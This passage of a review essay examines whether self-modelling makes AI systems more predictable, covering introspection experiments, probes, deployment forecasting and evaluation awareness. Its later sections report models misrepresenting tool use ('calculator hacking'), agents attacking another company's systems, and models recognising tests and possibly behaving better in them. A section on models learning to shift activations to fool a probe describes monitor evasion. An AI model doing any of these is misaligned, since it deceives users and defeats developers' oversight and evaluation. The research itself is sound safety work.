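Farrell and colleagues checked whether the schema simply made networks better at learning any second task. They trained networks with and without a schema on one picture task, retrained them on another, and found no significant difference. This is only weak evidence that there was none, because they calculated that the test had a statistical power of 11 per cent. The check also mainly concerns receivers, because only they had to learn a second task. It does not address whether the zeros in the senders' records made them easier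 to recognise.

### Painting a picture together

In another experiment, Farrell and colleagues had two networks colour in the same picture over many turns. On each turn, both networks chose some pixels to paint. They could see what each had painted before, but not what the other was about to paint. They shared a reward for each turn:

reward = 0.5 × new pixels / (1 + 1.7 × overlapping pixels)

If the two networks painted 40 new pixels without overlapping, they earned 20 points. A single pixel that both chose would have reduced this to about 7.4 points (20 / 2.7), so anticipating where the partner would paint helped a great deal.

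Pairs in which both networks had an attention schema earned an average reward of 2.04 over training, compared with 1.91 for mixed pairs and 1.76 for pairs without a schema. Pairs with two schemas overlapped on about 54.5 pixels per picture, compared with 54.9 for mixed pairs and 57.8 for pairs without a schema. Later in training, the pairs with two schemas painted more pixels per turn while their overlap decreased, so they did not reduce overlap simply by painting less.

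The mixed pairs provide the most direct evidence on predictability. The network with the schema came to paint few pixels, while its partner painted more and more. Farrell and colleagues infer that the partner had learned to predict the network with the schema. But a partner can easily avoid colliding with a network that paints few pixels, even if that network's choices are unpredictable. The researchers themselves mention that a network might become more predictable just by making simpler moves.

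This task is closer to predicting an agent's actions than anything in the two earlier experiments, but it measures prediction only through its effect on the reward. The researchers could easily measure it directly by training a separate network to predict which pixels each trained painter will choose on the next turn. They could then compare its accuracy for painters with and without a schema, using painters that paint the same number of pixels.

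### Agents that leave themselves messages

An earlier project took a different approach. In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) trained an agent to have a self-model that people could both read and trust, in order to close the gap between what a probe can read and what the agent uses. They distinguished two standards for a message decoded from an agent's memory. The message is correlationally faithful if the agent behaves as one would expect from the message. It is also causally faithful if changing the message changes the agent's behaviour to match.

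Their agent moved around a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms, each containing an identical-looking duck. Every duck had a made-up name, such as "dax" or "gavagai", which the agent could learn by entering its room and looking at it. The agent then received instructions to collect a particular duck, such as the gavagai, and earned a reward if it touched the right one. The names usually stayed the same between instructions but occasionally changed places, so the agent had to remember where each duck was and notice when its memory was wrong. A decoder turned the agent's memory into a message about which duck was in which room.

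Feeding this message back to the agent had almost no effect on its behaviour. The agent's memory already contained everything in the message, so the agent had no need to use the message during training. Roy and colleagues solved this by occasionally resetting the agent's memory during training to its state at the start of the episode, while letting the agent keep its latest message. After a reset, the agent had to rely on the message to find the right duck.

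In the most successful version, the agent learned from the rewards it earned after these resets. In another, it learned to act after a reset as it would have without one, and in a third, it learned to reconstruct the memory it had lost. All three versions became far more causally faithful than agents with ordinary decoders when the messages gave the locations of all four ducks. When the messages were sentences about a single duck, the effect was weaker, and the version that reconstructed its memory largely failed.

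Researchers could also steer the agent by resetting its memory and inserting a message that the gavagai was in a certain room. The agent tended to go there, and it could use true messages to earn more reward.

For predicting the agent, however, the more important result is that causal self-talk did not improve correlational faithfulness. Roy and colleagues measured this by checking whether the message, read while the agent was in the central room, matched the room it visited next. Ordinary decoders did about as well. So in familiar conditions, an observer who only wants to know where the agent will go can use a decoder that the agent doesn't use. Causal self-talk also lets the observer change the message to check whether the agent acts on it. That could be valuable in unfamiliar conditions, where a decoder might still extract information that no longer guides the agent, but Roy and colleagues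 left open how well the method works there.

The self-model was also limited to the agent's beliefs about the ducks. It left out the agent's goals and plans, which the observer already knew from the instructions. Training it required the true location of every duck as a label. Each reset erased the agent's whole memory of the episode, so the message had to contain everything that mattered for the agent's behaviour. Roy and colleagues consider this unrealistic in more complex environments.

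### Learning from damage to oneself

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) proposes a method called *Self-Interventional Learning*, in which a network disables some of its own parts, records how much its output changes, and trains a self-model to predict what would happen if it disabled others.

Tomaszewski's main tests used an artificial system with 24 parts, whose roles he knew but did not give to the self-model. Some parts were redundant pairs, in which either part could do the work of both. Testing parts one at a time does not reveal such a pair. For example, disabling either part might change the output by 0.01, while disabling both changes it by 0.30. The interaction between them is 0.30 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.28. A self-model that added up the individual effects would predict a change of only 0.02.

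The more pairs the system tested, the better it predicted the effects of pairs it had never tested. Its average error fell from 0.0335 with 4 tested pairs to 0.0148 with 56 of the 276 possible pairs. In a further experiment, Tomaszewski shuffled the outcomes among the pairs before the self-model learned from them, and its error was more than five times as large. The self-model correctly identified the direction of the interaction for 58 of 60 redundant pairs, but it was unreliable for pairs whose parts contribute only when both are working.

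Simpler methods often did as well. Most pairs did not interact much, so adding up the individual effects gave the lowest error overall. When the system chose between possible changes to itself, using the self-model was clearly better than choosing at random, but not significantly better than a policy based directly on remembered test results. In a separate test on a photograph classifier, choosing repairs with a learned model gave no advantage over trying the same number of repairs directly.

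These results concern how a system responds to damage, not which actions it will choose. Such predictions could help a developer who worries about hardware faults or plans to remove parts of a network to save memory. But the self-model learns only from a list of interventions and their measured effects, so anyone who could disable the same parts would obtain the same list and could train the same model. Tomaszewski says that "self-knowledge" in his sense implies no privileged epistemic status. The experiments on the artificial system also do not test the hypothesis of Premakumar and colleagues, because learning the self-model did not change the system it described.

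### An experiment that would decide the question

To find out whether self-modelling makes agents easier to predict, researchers would have to train agents that differ only in this respect and then measure how well outsiders predict their actions. Sokoban would be a convenient setting, since Chung and colleagues have already measured how accurately a separate network can predict the next five moves of agents that play it. The researchers could train many agents of each of the following kinds, all with the same architecture and the same reward:

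1. Agents with no additional task.
2. Agents that also predict their own activations.
3. Agents with a penalty on large activations, adjusted until they are as simple as the self-predicting agents by measures such as the RLCT.
4. Agents that predict the activations of a different network, which stays fixed throughout training. They have as much additional work as the self-predicting agents, but cannot make their targets any easier.

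For each agent, the researchers would train the same kind of outside predictor on the same amount of recorded play. One predictor would receive only the board and the agent's past moves, and another would also receive the agent's inner state. The researchers would test both on ordinary levels and on levels unlike those the agent had trained on.

The comparison should include only agents that play about equally well. An agent that has failed to learn may be very predictable because it walks into the same wall until time runs out, and too much weight on self-modelling could cause this failure. The researchers should also report how much each predictor improves on a baseline that uses only how often the agent makes each move, so that an agent is not rated more predictable just because it usually moves in the same direction.

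Suppose the behaviour-only predictor got all five moves right 40 per cent of the time for ordinary agents, 50 per cent for self-predicting agents and 49 per cent for agents with the activation penalty. Ordinary regularisation would then provide almost all of the benefit, and it is simpler to add and does not require the agent to model anything. If instead the agents with the penalty and those that predicted a different network both stayed at 40 per cent, that would be good evidence that self-modelling itself makes agents easier to predict. If only the predictor with access to the inner state improved, self-modelling would have made the agents easier to predict from their inner state, but not from their behaviour alone.

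## Whether language models describe themselves better than outsiders can

A developer can ask a language model what it would do in a given situation and get a fluent answer, which is impossible with a network that plays Sokoban. Researchers disagree about what such answers are based on. Language models learn from huge amounts of text in which people and fictional robots describe themselves, so they can produce a plausible self-description without using any information about their own workings. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard kind of network for language, because its developers trained it to say so.

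*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that says "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication." The statement may be true, but if the model's training included many corrections of its multiplication, anyone who read those corrections could have reached the same conclusion. To find out whether a model knows something about itself, researchers therefore need to know what an outsider could have worked out.

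### Privileged access

A system has privileged access if it can use information about its own states that an outside observer of its behaviour cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with hunger. People know that they are hungry without watching themselves, while others have to judge from their expression, their words or a physiological measurement. To test a language model, researchers compare its statements about itself with the guesses of an outsider who has the same public information. If the outsider is equally accurate, the model's statements are not evidence of privileged access, even if they are all true.

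Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, also take computation into account. By their definition, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person correctly concludes that they have a fever, but this isn't introspection, because anyone could have learned the same thing by reading the thermometer.

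Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan had proposed a looser definition, under which a model introspects if it describes one of its states accurately and that state helped cause the description. In their example, a model wrote a sentence about elephants and judged from it whether its own "temperature", a setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words, was high or low.

Song and colleagues repeated this with four models from OpenAI and Google but varied the request. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature when asked for a "factual" one, whatever the real setting was. Other models that saw the same request and sentence guessed the temperature as well as the model that wrote the sentence. None of the models did better than chance, so these self-reports would be useless to a developer under either definition.

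### Self-prediction against cross-prediction

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model could predict its own behavior better than a second model could. They first fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a narrower set of examples) to answer questions about its own hypothetical output. For example, they gave it "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of what it would write next. If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Other questions asked whether it would give an even number, or whether it would choose the option that makes more money. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They checked its answer by giving it the original prompt in a separate conversation.

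They then fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first one. Both models trained on the same number of examples and were tested on tasks that neither had trained on. If predicting the first model only required learning from examples of its behaviour, the first model should have had no consistent advantage over the second. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for Llama 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

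| Predictor | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 49.4 |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted themselves better than the other model could. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so general ability cannot explain why Llama predicted itself better than GPT-4o did. More data did not close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. But the models needed training to predict themselves well. Before training, GPT-4o was right about itself 32.6 per cent of the time, roughly what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. The older GPT-3.5 gained less than one percentage point from predicting itself.

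The models also learned roughly how often they would give different answers, although their training examples included only the most likely one. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. If asked for the second character of its answer, a perfect self-predictor would say "a" 70 per cent of the time and "e" 30 per cent. On one task with animal names, training Llama to predict itself reduced the average error in its predicted proportions from 23.0 to 8.7 points. Training another model to predict Llama reduced that model's error only to 21.3 points.

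In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the self-predicting GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from another company's model, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. This suggests that the model was not just repeating stored facts about itself.

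Self-prediction training might also have made the models' behaviour simpler, as Premakumar and colleagues proposed for smaller networks. That would have made the models easier to predict without giving them any access to their own states. Binder and colleagues tested this on prompts to which the trained and untrained models gave equally varied answers, and the advantage of self-prediction remained.

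The researchers tentatively explain this as self-simulation. When asked about its hypothetical output, a model may work out internally what it would write and then extract the second character. A model can't write a whole story internally before giving a one-word answer, which would explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

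If self-simulation is the right explanation, the model predicts itself better than an outside model does because it contains its own policy. The developer also has that policy, and Binder and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who wants to know what a model would do in one of these situations can run it. Their result is good evidence of privileged access in a narrow sense, but it does not let developers predict anything they could not already predict.

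### Similar models

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that the outside models in this comparison were too unlike the models they had to predict. Llama and GPT-4o were trained on different data. A model may predict itself best only because it is more similar to itself than to any other model. A fairer comparison would use an outside model nearly identical to the one it has to predict.

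The researchers tested 21 openly available models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that started their training. None had been trained in self-prediction. For pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical detail, the researchers measured each model's preference directly by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two sentences. A model that gives the correct sentence eight times the probability of the other has a preference of ln 8, or about 2.1. They also asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. If models can introspect, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

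Answers matched probabilities somewhat better when the two came from similar models, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. The results were the same for a simpler task, in which the models chose the better of two words to continue a text. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities on the grammar task was never above 0.25.

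Yet the models were good at grammar by both measures. Their answers were mostly right about English, but the researchers could learn little from them about the preferences behind the models' own sentences. A developer who checked only whether the answers were correct might easily have concluded that the models were reporting their own knowledge.

The two studies are compatible, because Binder and colleagues also found almost no self-knowledge before training. It is still unknown whether the advantage that appears after training would remain if the model were compared with a near-twin. Researchers could test this by taking two models that differ only in their random starting point and fine-tuning both to predict the behavior of one of them. If both did equally well, similarity between the models would explain the advantage, and a developer could use the twin's predictions instead.

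### Labels that outsiders can guess

Some researchers have tried to test self-knowledge more directly by asking models to predict measurements of their own activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues showed a model sentences, each with a label that depended on the model's activations as it read the sentence. After enough examples, the model could predict the labels of new sentences. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked whether an outsider could do the same.

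Their outsider was a linear probe that received only input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers a model looks up for each word before it processes a text. These embeddings contain no information about what the model does with the text. Given the same number of examples, the probe predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. The sentences described good and bad actions, and a label derived from activations can easily reflect that difference in meaning.

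Singh and colleagues then trained a probe on randomly shuffled labels to create new labels unrelated to meaning. The model's accuracy dropped almost to that of always choosing the more common label. So the model succeeded only when an outsider could have guessed the labels from the text, without access to the model's activations. This is evidence against the model having general access to its own activations, but the new labels were arbitrary and may not have reflected anything the model uses. A model might still be able to report something that guides its behaviour.

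Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues got a similar result in a test where a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, for instance by presenting Rome as the capital of France. The model had to predict how strongly its activations favoured each answer. A probe that received only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome" beat two models by 1 to 9 percentage points. This comparison was less even, because the probe learned from up to 450 examples and the models from 30.

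### Reports of trained-in habits

A general statement about a model's dispositions would be more useful to a developer. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code, without training them to describe the behavior. As Song and colleagues recount, the models could then describe it explicitly, for example by saying that the code they write is insecure. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different considerations. A model choosing between flats, for example, might learn to give daylight a lot of weight and kitchen size very little. According to Singh and colleagues, the models reported their weights accurately.

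Song and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the insecure code result. The text models first learn from may already connect unsafe code with people who say they write it, so training on the code could also make the matching description more likely. This explanation works less well for random weights, which no earlier text could have linked to a description. Plunkett and colleagues themselves note that the models may have stored facts about their habits rather than observed their own decisions as they made them.

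Stored facts could be enough for a developer. If accurate, they amount to an explicit self-model and could supply the kind of general rule that would have helped the developers of the CoinRun agent. But the researchers in these experiments had planted the habits and knew what to ask about. The reports would be more valuable if they revealed habits that nobody had intended or suspected. A stored description could also become outdated if later training changed the behaviour but not the description.

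### Concept injection

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models can report an internal state that a researcher has induced in them. He sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and the model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output. The model must also have registered the state internally before putting it into words. Otherwise, a network in which someone stimulates the word "love" might complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love" without recognising anything about itself.

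To represent a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations in response to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for the same request with other words. He then added the result to the model's activations during a different conversation:

new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

In that conversation, researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

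Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and location in the network. None of Anthropic's production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the result. Random vectors were much less effective, and the model detected only 9 out of 100 even at a higher strength.

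The low rate of false alarms makes a positive report much more informative than a denial. Suppose a model reports one injection in five and never gives a false alarm, and half of all trials include an injection. A positive report then shows that an injection occurred, but a denial only lowers the probability of one from 50 to 44 per cent. In one trial where the injected concept was "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

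The explanation in the prompt also affected the results. When Lindsey left it out and only asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model said yes in 20 per cent of trials without an injection and in 42 per cent with one. Only 2 of 50 answers with an injection suggested that it had recognised the concept. A developer who does not already suspect interference would therefore learn little by asking the model.

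In another experiment, Lindsey made the model begin its reply with an out-of-place word such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that word. The model normally called the word an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread into its activations before the word, the model tended to accept the word as intended. This is evidence that the model uses its earlier activations to judge what it meant to do. It also shows that someone who can alter those activations can make the model claim an intention it never had.

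### What the models detect

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent answers, Qwen reported between 4 and 54 per cent of injections, depending on where in the network they were made, but named the right concept in only 1 to 14 per cent. Llama reported at most 32 per cent and named the right concept in at most 13 per cent. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

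The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 75 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. A model may name the right concept only because the injection also makes it more likely to talk about that concept. In support of this, they found that Qwen identified far fewer concepts when the injection stopped before the model began to answer.

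Some of the models' positive answers probably weren't reports of anything. With one of the injection settings that Lederman and Mahowald considered most reliable, Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. In 16 per cent of coherent trials, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than either of these, which is evidence of real detection, but the raw detection rate overstates how often it detected them.

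Singh and colleagues tested whether the models detect injections in particular or just anything unusual. They added trials without an injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often classified these trials as injections. Even when the models could choose between "injection", "manipulated prompt" and "nothing", they couldn't reliably tell injections from manipulated prompts.

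Lindsey's account allows for both findings. He accepts that a model may register only some property of an injected thought, such as that it is unusual in the context. Singh and colleagues object that a simple rule could produce the same reports, for instance one that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activity exceeds a threshold. They do not claim that the models cannot introspect, and they point out that a system could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them.

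Such a rule could help someone detect interference, whether or not it counts as introspection. But it would provide no information about a model's plans, and an outsider with access to the activations could apply the same rule without asking the model.

### Training reports to follow the state

A model's report can be accurate even if it relies on something other than the state it describes. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this causal bypass in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. Roy and colleagues found a similar problem in the duck-finding agent, whose decoded messages were accurate although the agent did not use them.

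Tang and colleagues trained small language models to report a single internal value, such as the activation of one neuron at a particular word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports were highly accurate on new text. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's activation with a different value while the model was running. For neurons in the later layers, the reports tracked the new values no better than chance unless the word was near the end of the text. The model had apparently learned to estimate the activation from other information instead of reading it directly.

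The remedy was to overwrite the activation during training as well, and to train the model to report the new value, so that it could no longer reliably infer the value from other information. Its reports then followed the overwritten values much more closely and were no less accurate on natural ones. They were also more accurate on unfamiliar material, such as Bengali text for a model trained on English.

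The training did not carry over to neurons or layers the models had not practised on. Developers also don't need to ask a model for a neuron's activation, since software can read it directly. Tang and colleagues chose such simple states because they could check every answer. To train a model to report a goal in the same way, researchers would first have to find the goal in its activations and know how to change it, which would already give them much of what they wanted from the report.

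### Reading activations from outside

Other researchers translate a model's activations into language instead of asking the model about itself. One approach trains a separate model to answer questions about activations taken from the model under study. Another inserts the activations into a language model as it runs, so that the text it produces describes them. The result may read like a self-report, but it is an outside description based on the model's internal state. These methods need the same checks as self-reports, because they could also rely on clues that merely accompany the state they describe.

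Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared a model's own answers with those of a simpler outside method, a linear probe. The model, OLMo 3 32B, read nine numbered sentences while the researchers disturbed its activations at one of them, and then had to say which one. The researchers also used the probe to guess the sentence from the model's activations just before it answered. A random guess would be right 11.1 per cent of the time.

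Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's answers were still no better than chance. By the end, the probe reached 99.1 per cent and the model 89.6. When the researchers disturbed the network a few layers further in, the finished model's accuracy fell to 37.7 per cent. The probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time before the model had learned anything, so the network's structure alone carries some of this information forward.

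The comparison slightly favoured the probe, which learned from 288 labelled trials while the model had no examples. Still, the early result shows that information can be easy to read from a model's activations when the model cannot report it. Rubin and colleagues add that the successful reports may show only that the model can easily access this particular information. They do not show that the model could explain its reasoning equally well.

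A developer deciding whether to rely on a self-report mainly needs to know how accurate it is on the question at hand. In one of Binder and colleagues' tests, models had to predict whether Llama 70B would change its answer when a user questioned it or gave it a hint. After training, Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent. Llama showed no sign of privileged access here, but both models did much better than guessing, which would have been right half the time. A developer could have used GPT-4o's predictions instead of Llama's self-reports without losing accuracy.

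Self-reports could still be useful when they take less work than the alternatives. A probe needs labelled examples of the state it detects, and an outside model needs many examples of the behaviour it predicts. A model that could reliably describe its own dispositions would save this work, and developers could ask it about situations that are too dangerous or expensive to stage. But they would first have to check that its answers are reliable, using outside evidence about at least some of those dispositions. The model might also have reasons to answer falsely, and the same self-knowledge might help it recognise when someone is testing it.

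Outside methods would become unreliable if a model could disguise its activations. Lindsey found that when a prompt tells models to think about a word such as "aquariums" while copying out an unrelated sentence, they represent that word more strongly. Aoki and colleagues set a harder task, in which the prompt did not reveal what to change. Their models had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and received a score after each. The score came from a probe that measured, for example, how positively the model's activations represented the sentence. A model had to find out by trial and error which internal change would raise the score.

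Of 120 combinations of model, text, layer and measure, 45 showed a statistically significant effect in the right direction. All the effects were small, and most of the significant ones came from one set of texts. The probe's readings also tended to rise when the scores were random, so much of the change was unrelated to the feedback. The four models were fairly small by current standards, and the probes were right only 73 per cent of the time on average, which may have hidden some control. Aoki and colleagues find the result mildly reassuring for developers who monitor activations, but recommend repeating the test as models become more capable.

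## How well developers have anticipated deployed language-model agents

Companies that release language models predict how a model will behave mostly by testing it, rather than by relying on its own account of itself. They sometimes estimate how often it will misbehave in use, and occasionally publish how accurate those estimates were. Newer language models seem to know more about their own situation than older ones, so the published results offer a rough check on the claim that systems that know more about themselves are easier to predict.

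### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A test may contain a few thousand queries, while a popular model answers billions a day, so a behaviour that never appears in the test may still appear in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast such behaviour from tests in which it does not occur.

The researchers start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000, asking once will almost certainly produce a refusal, but the elicitation probability is still 1 in 10,000. Researchers can often calculate such small numbers directly, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive pieces in a particular harmful reply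 gives the probability of that reply.

Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. If *Q*(*n*) is the level that only one query in *n* reaches, Jones and colleagues find that for large *n* it roughly follows

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

The developer estimates the constants *C* and *k* from the ten riskiest queries in the test. In a test of 1,000 queries, for example, the tenth-riskiest might have an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4 over a tenfold increase in *n*, the number of queries, so the formula predicts that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should therefore have a probability of about 10⁻², and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10⁻¹. The developer has probably seen no harmful replies in the test, but should expect some user to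 find a request that elicits one about one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for help with making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all models and sample sizes, 72 per cent were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been much larger. They also forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose power-seeking and similar answers to multiple-choice questions, and were wrong by 5 percentage points on average. In the cases that matter most, where the model had not favoured such an answer in the test, the error was 14 points.

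The "deployments" in this study were larger batches of the same kind of computer-generated queries, so the errors come from extrapolation alone. In real deployments, users also ask new kinds of questions, and attackers adapt to the model.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In late 2025, researchers at OpenAI proposed a more realistic test: take real conversations with an earlier model, remove its last reply and have the new model write another. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to check how well this test predicts the behaviour of released models. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools, and had another model label the replies.

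For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they looked at the rates in actual use. These were not strictly pre-release forecasts, because they incorporated a change made to the method after the model's release. For three earlier models, the researchers made the predictions in retrospect. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which summarizes the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors about ten times larger.

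OpenAI's usual tests consist of difficult prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half. Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially, though a developer does not know beforehand which categories those will be.

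The least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 answer its own past conversations again. A perfect simulation would have matched the rates in actual use, but this one differed for several categories. They calculate that a faithful simulation would have reduced their largest error to a factor of about 2.5. The simulation did reproduce calculator hacking when they applied it retrospectively to GPT-5.1, the first model to show the behavior, so an audit before release would have revealed the problem.

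This method runs the model's actual policy and uses recorded conversations in place of a world model. As with the simulated Sokoban agents, an inaccurate environment caused many of the largest errors. The forecasters did not ask the model to predict its own behavior or need to know whether it could.

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because their actions depend on files and services that keep changing. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, with a second model supplying the tools' responses. When this second model had the original records and a copy of the code, a third model could hardly tell simulated runs from real ones. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in these simulations, it misbehaved at rates close to the real ones.

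Developers still cannot predict very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit of prediction at about one failure in 200,000 messages. Past conversations also may not trigger failures that depend on a new ability. OpenAI did not anticipate that its agents would attack another company's systems during an evaluation in July 2026.

Companies report some of these comparisons in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. In the card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI warns that error rates on its difficult prompts do not represent average use. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because this result compares two models in simulation, it does not show how well the simulation matched later use. OpenAI also notes that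 the model may detect that it is being tested, a limitation that affects all kinds of tests.

### When a model recognises a test

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test, saying so in its written reasoning, and acting differently because of it. Only the last directly makes a developer's forecast less accurate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the conversations it classifies as tests and in 10 per cent of the others. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 5 per cent of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in 2.8 per cent of tests and 9.6 per cent of real conversations, so a developer relying on the tests would underestimate the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of more than three.

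The best-known measurement comes from a September 2025 paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. During one experimental run in the training of OpenAI's o3 model, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) add, in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, that this stage of training aimed only at capabilities and included no alignment tests.

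Apollo then found similar reasoning in a released model. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness that it was in an alignment test in 14 per cent of samples, and that Apollo could not rule out that the model behaved better in its tests than it does in use.

Williams and colleagues compared tests of GPT-5.2 with its real conversations. Separate copies of the model judged whether each conversation was a test, and monitors searched the model's reasoning for remarks about alignment tests and about oversight or grading in general. The table gives the percentage of conversations in each category.

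| Source of conversations | Judged to be a test | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Simulated use | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100 | 0 | 29.06 |

The best argument for replaying conversations is that the model classifies real and simulated conversations as likely tests about equally often. Even if it behaves better when it does so, most of the distortion should cancel out when the two are compared.

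*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. The chance that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each company did best. The ratings also depended partly on which model had written the replies. Every judging model rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use, and replacing up to nine of the final messages did not remove this effect.

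According to the news outlet Transformer, GPT-6 Astra mentions being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it writes down less of its reasoning. Apollo concluded that this limited the value of its own tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess one model's alignment for the same reason. Anthropic's June 2026 system card states that Claude Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of tests and does not always put it into words. The severity of the problem varies. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned being tested in fewer than 5 per cent of cases under every condition.

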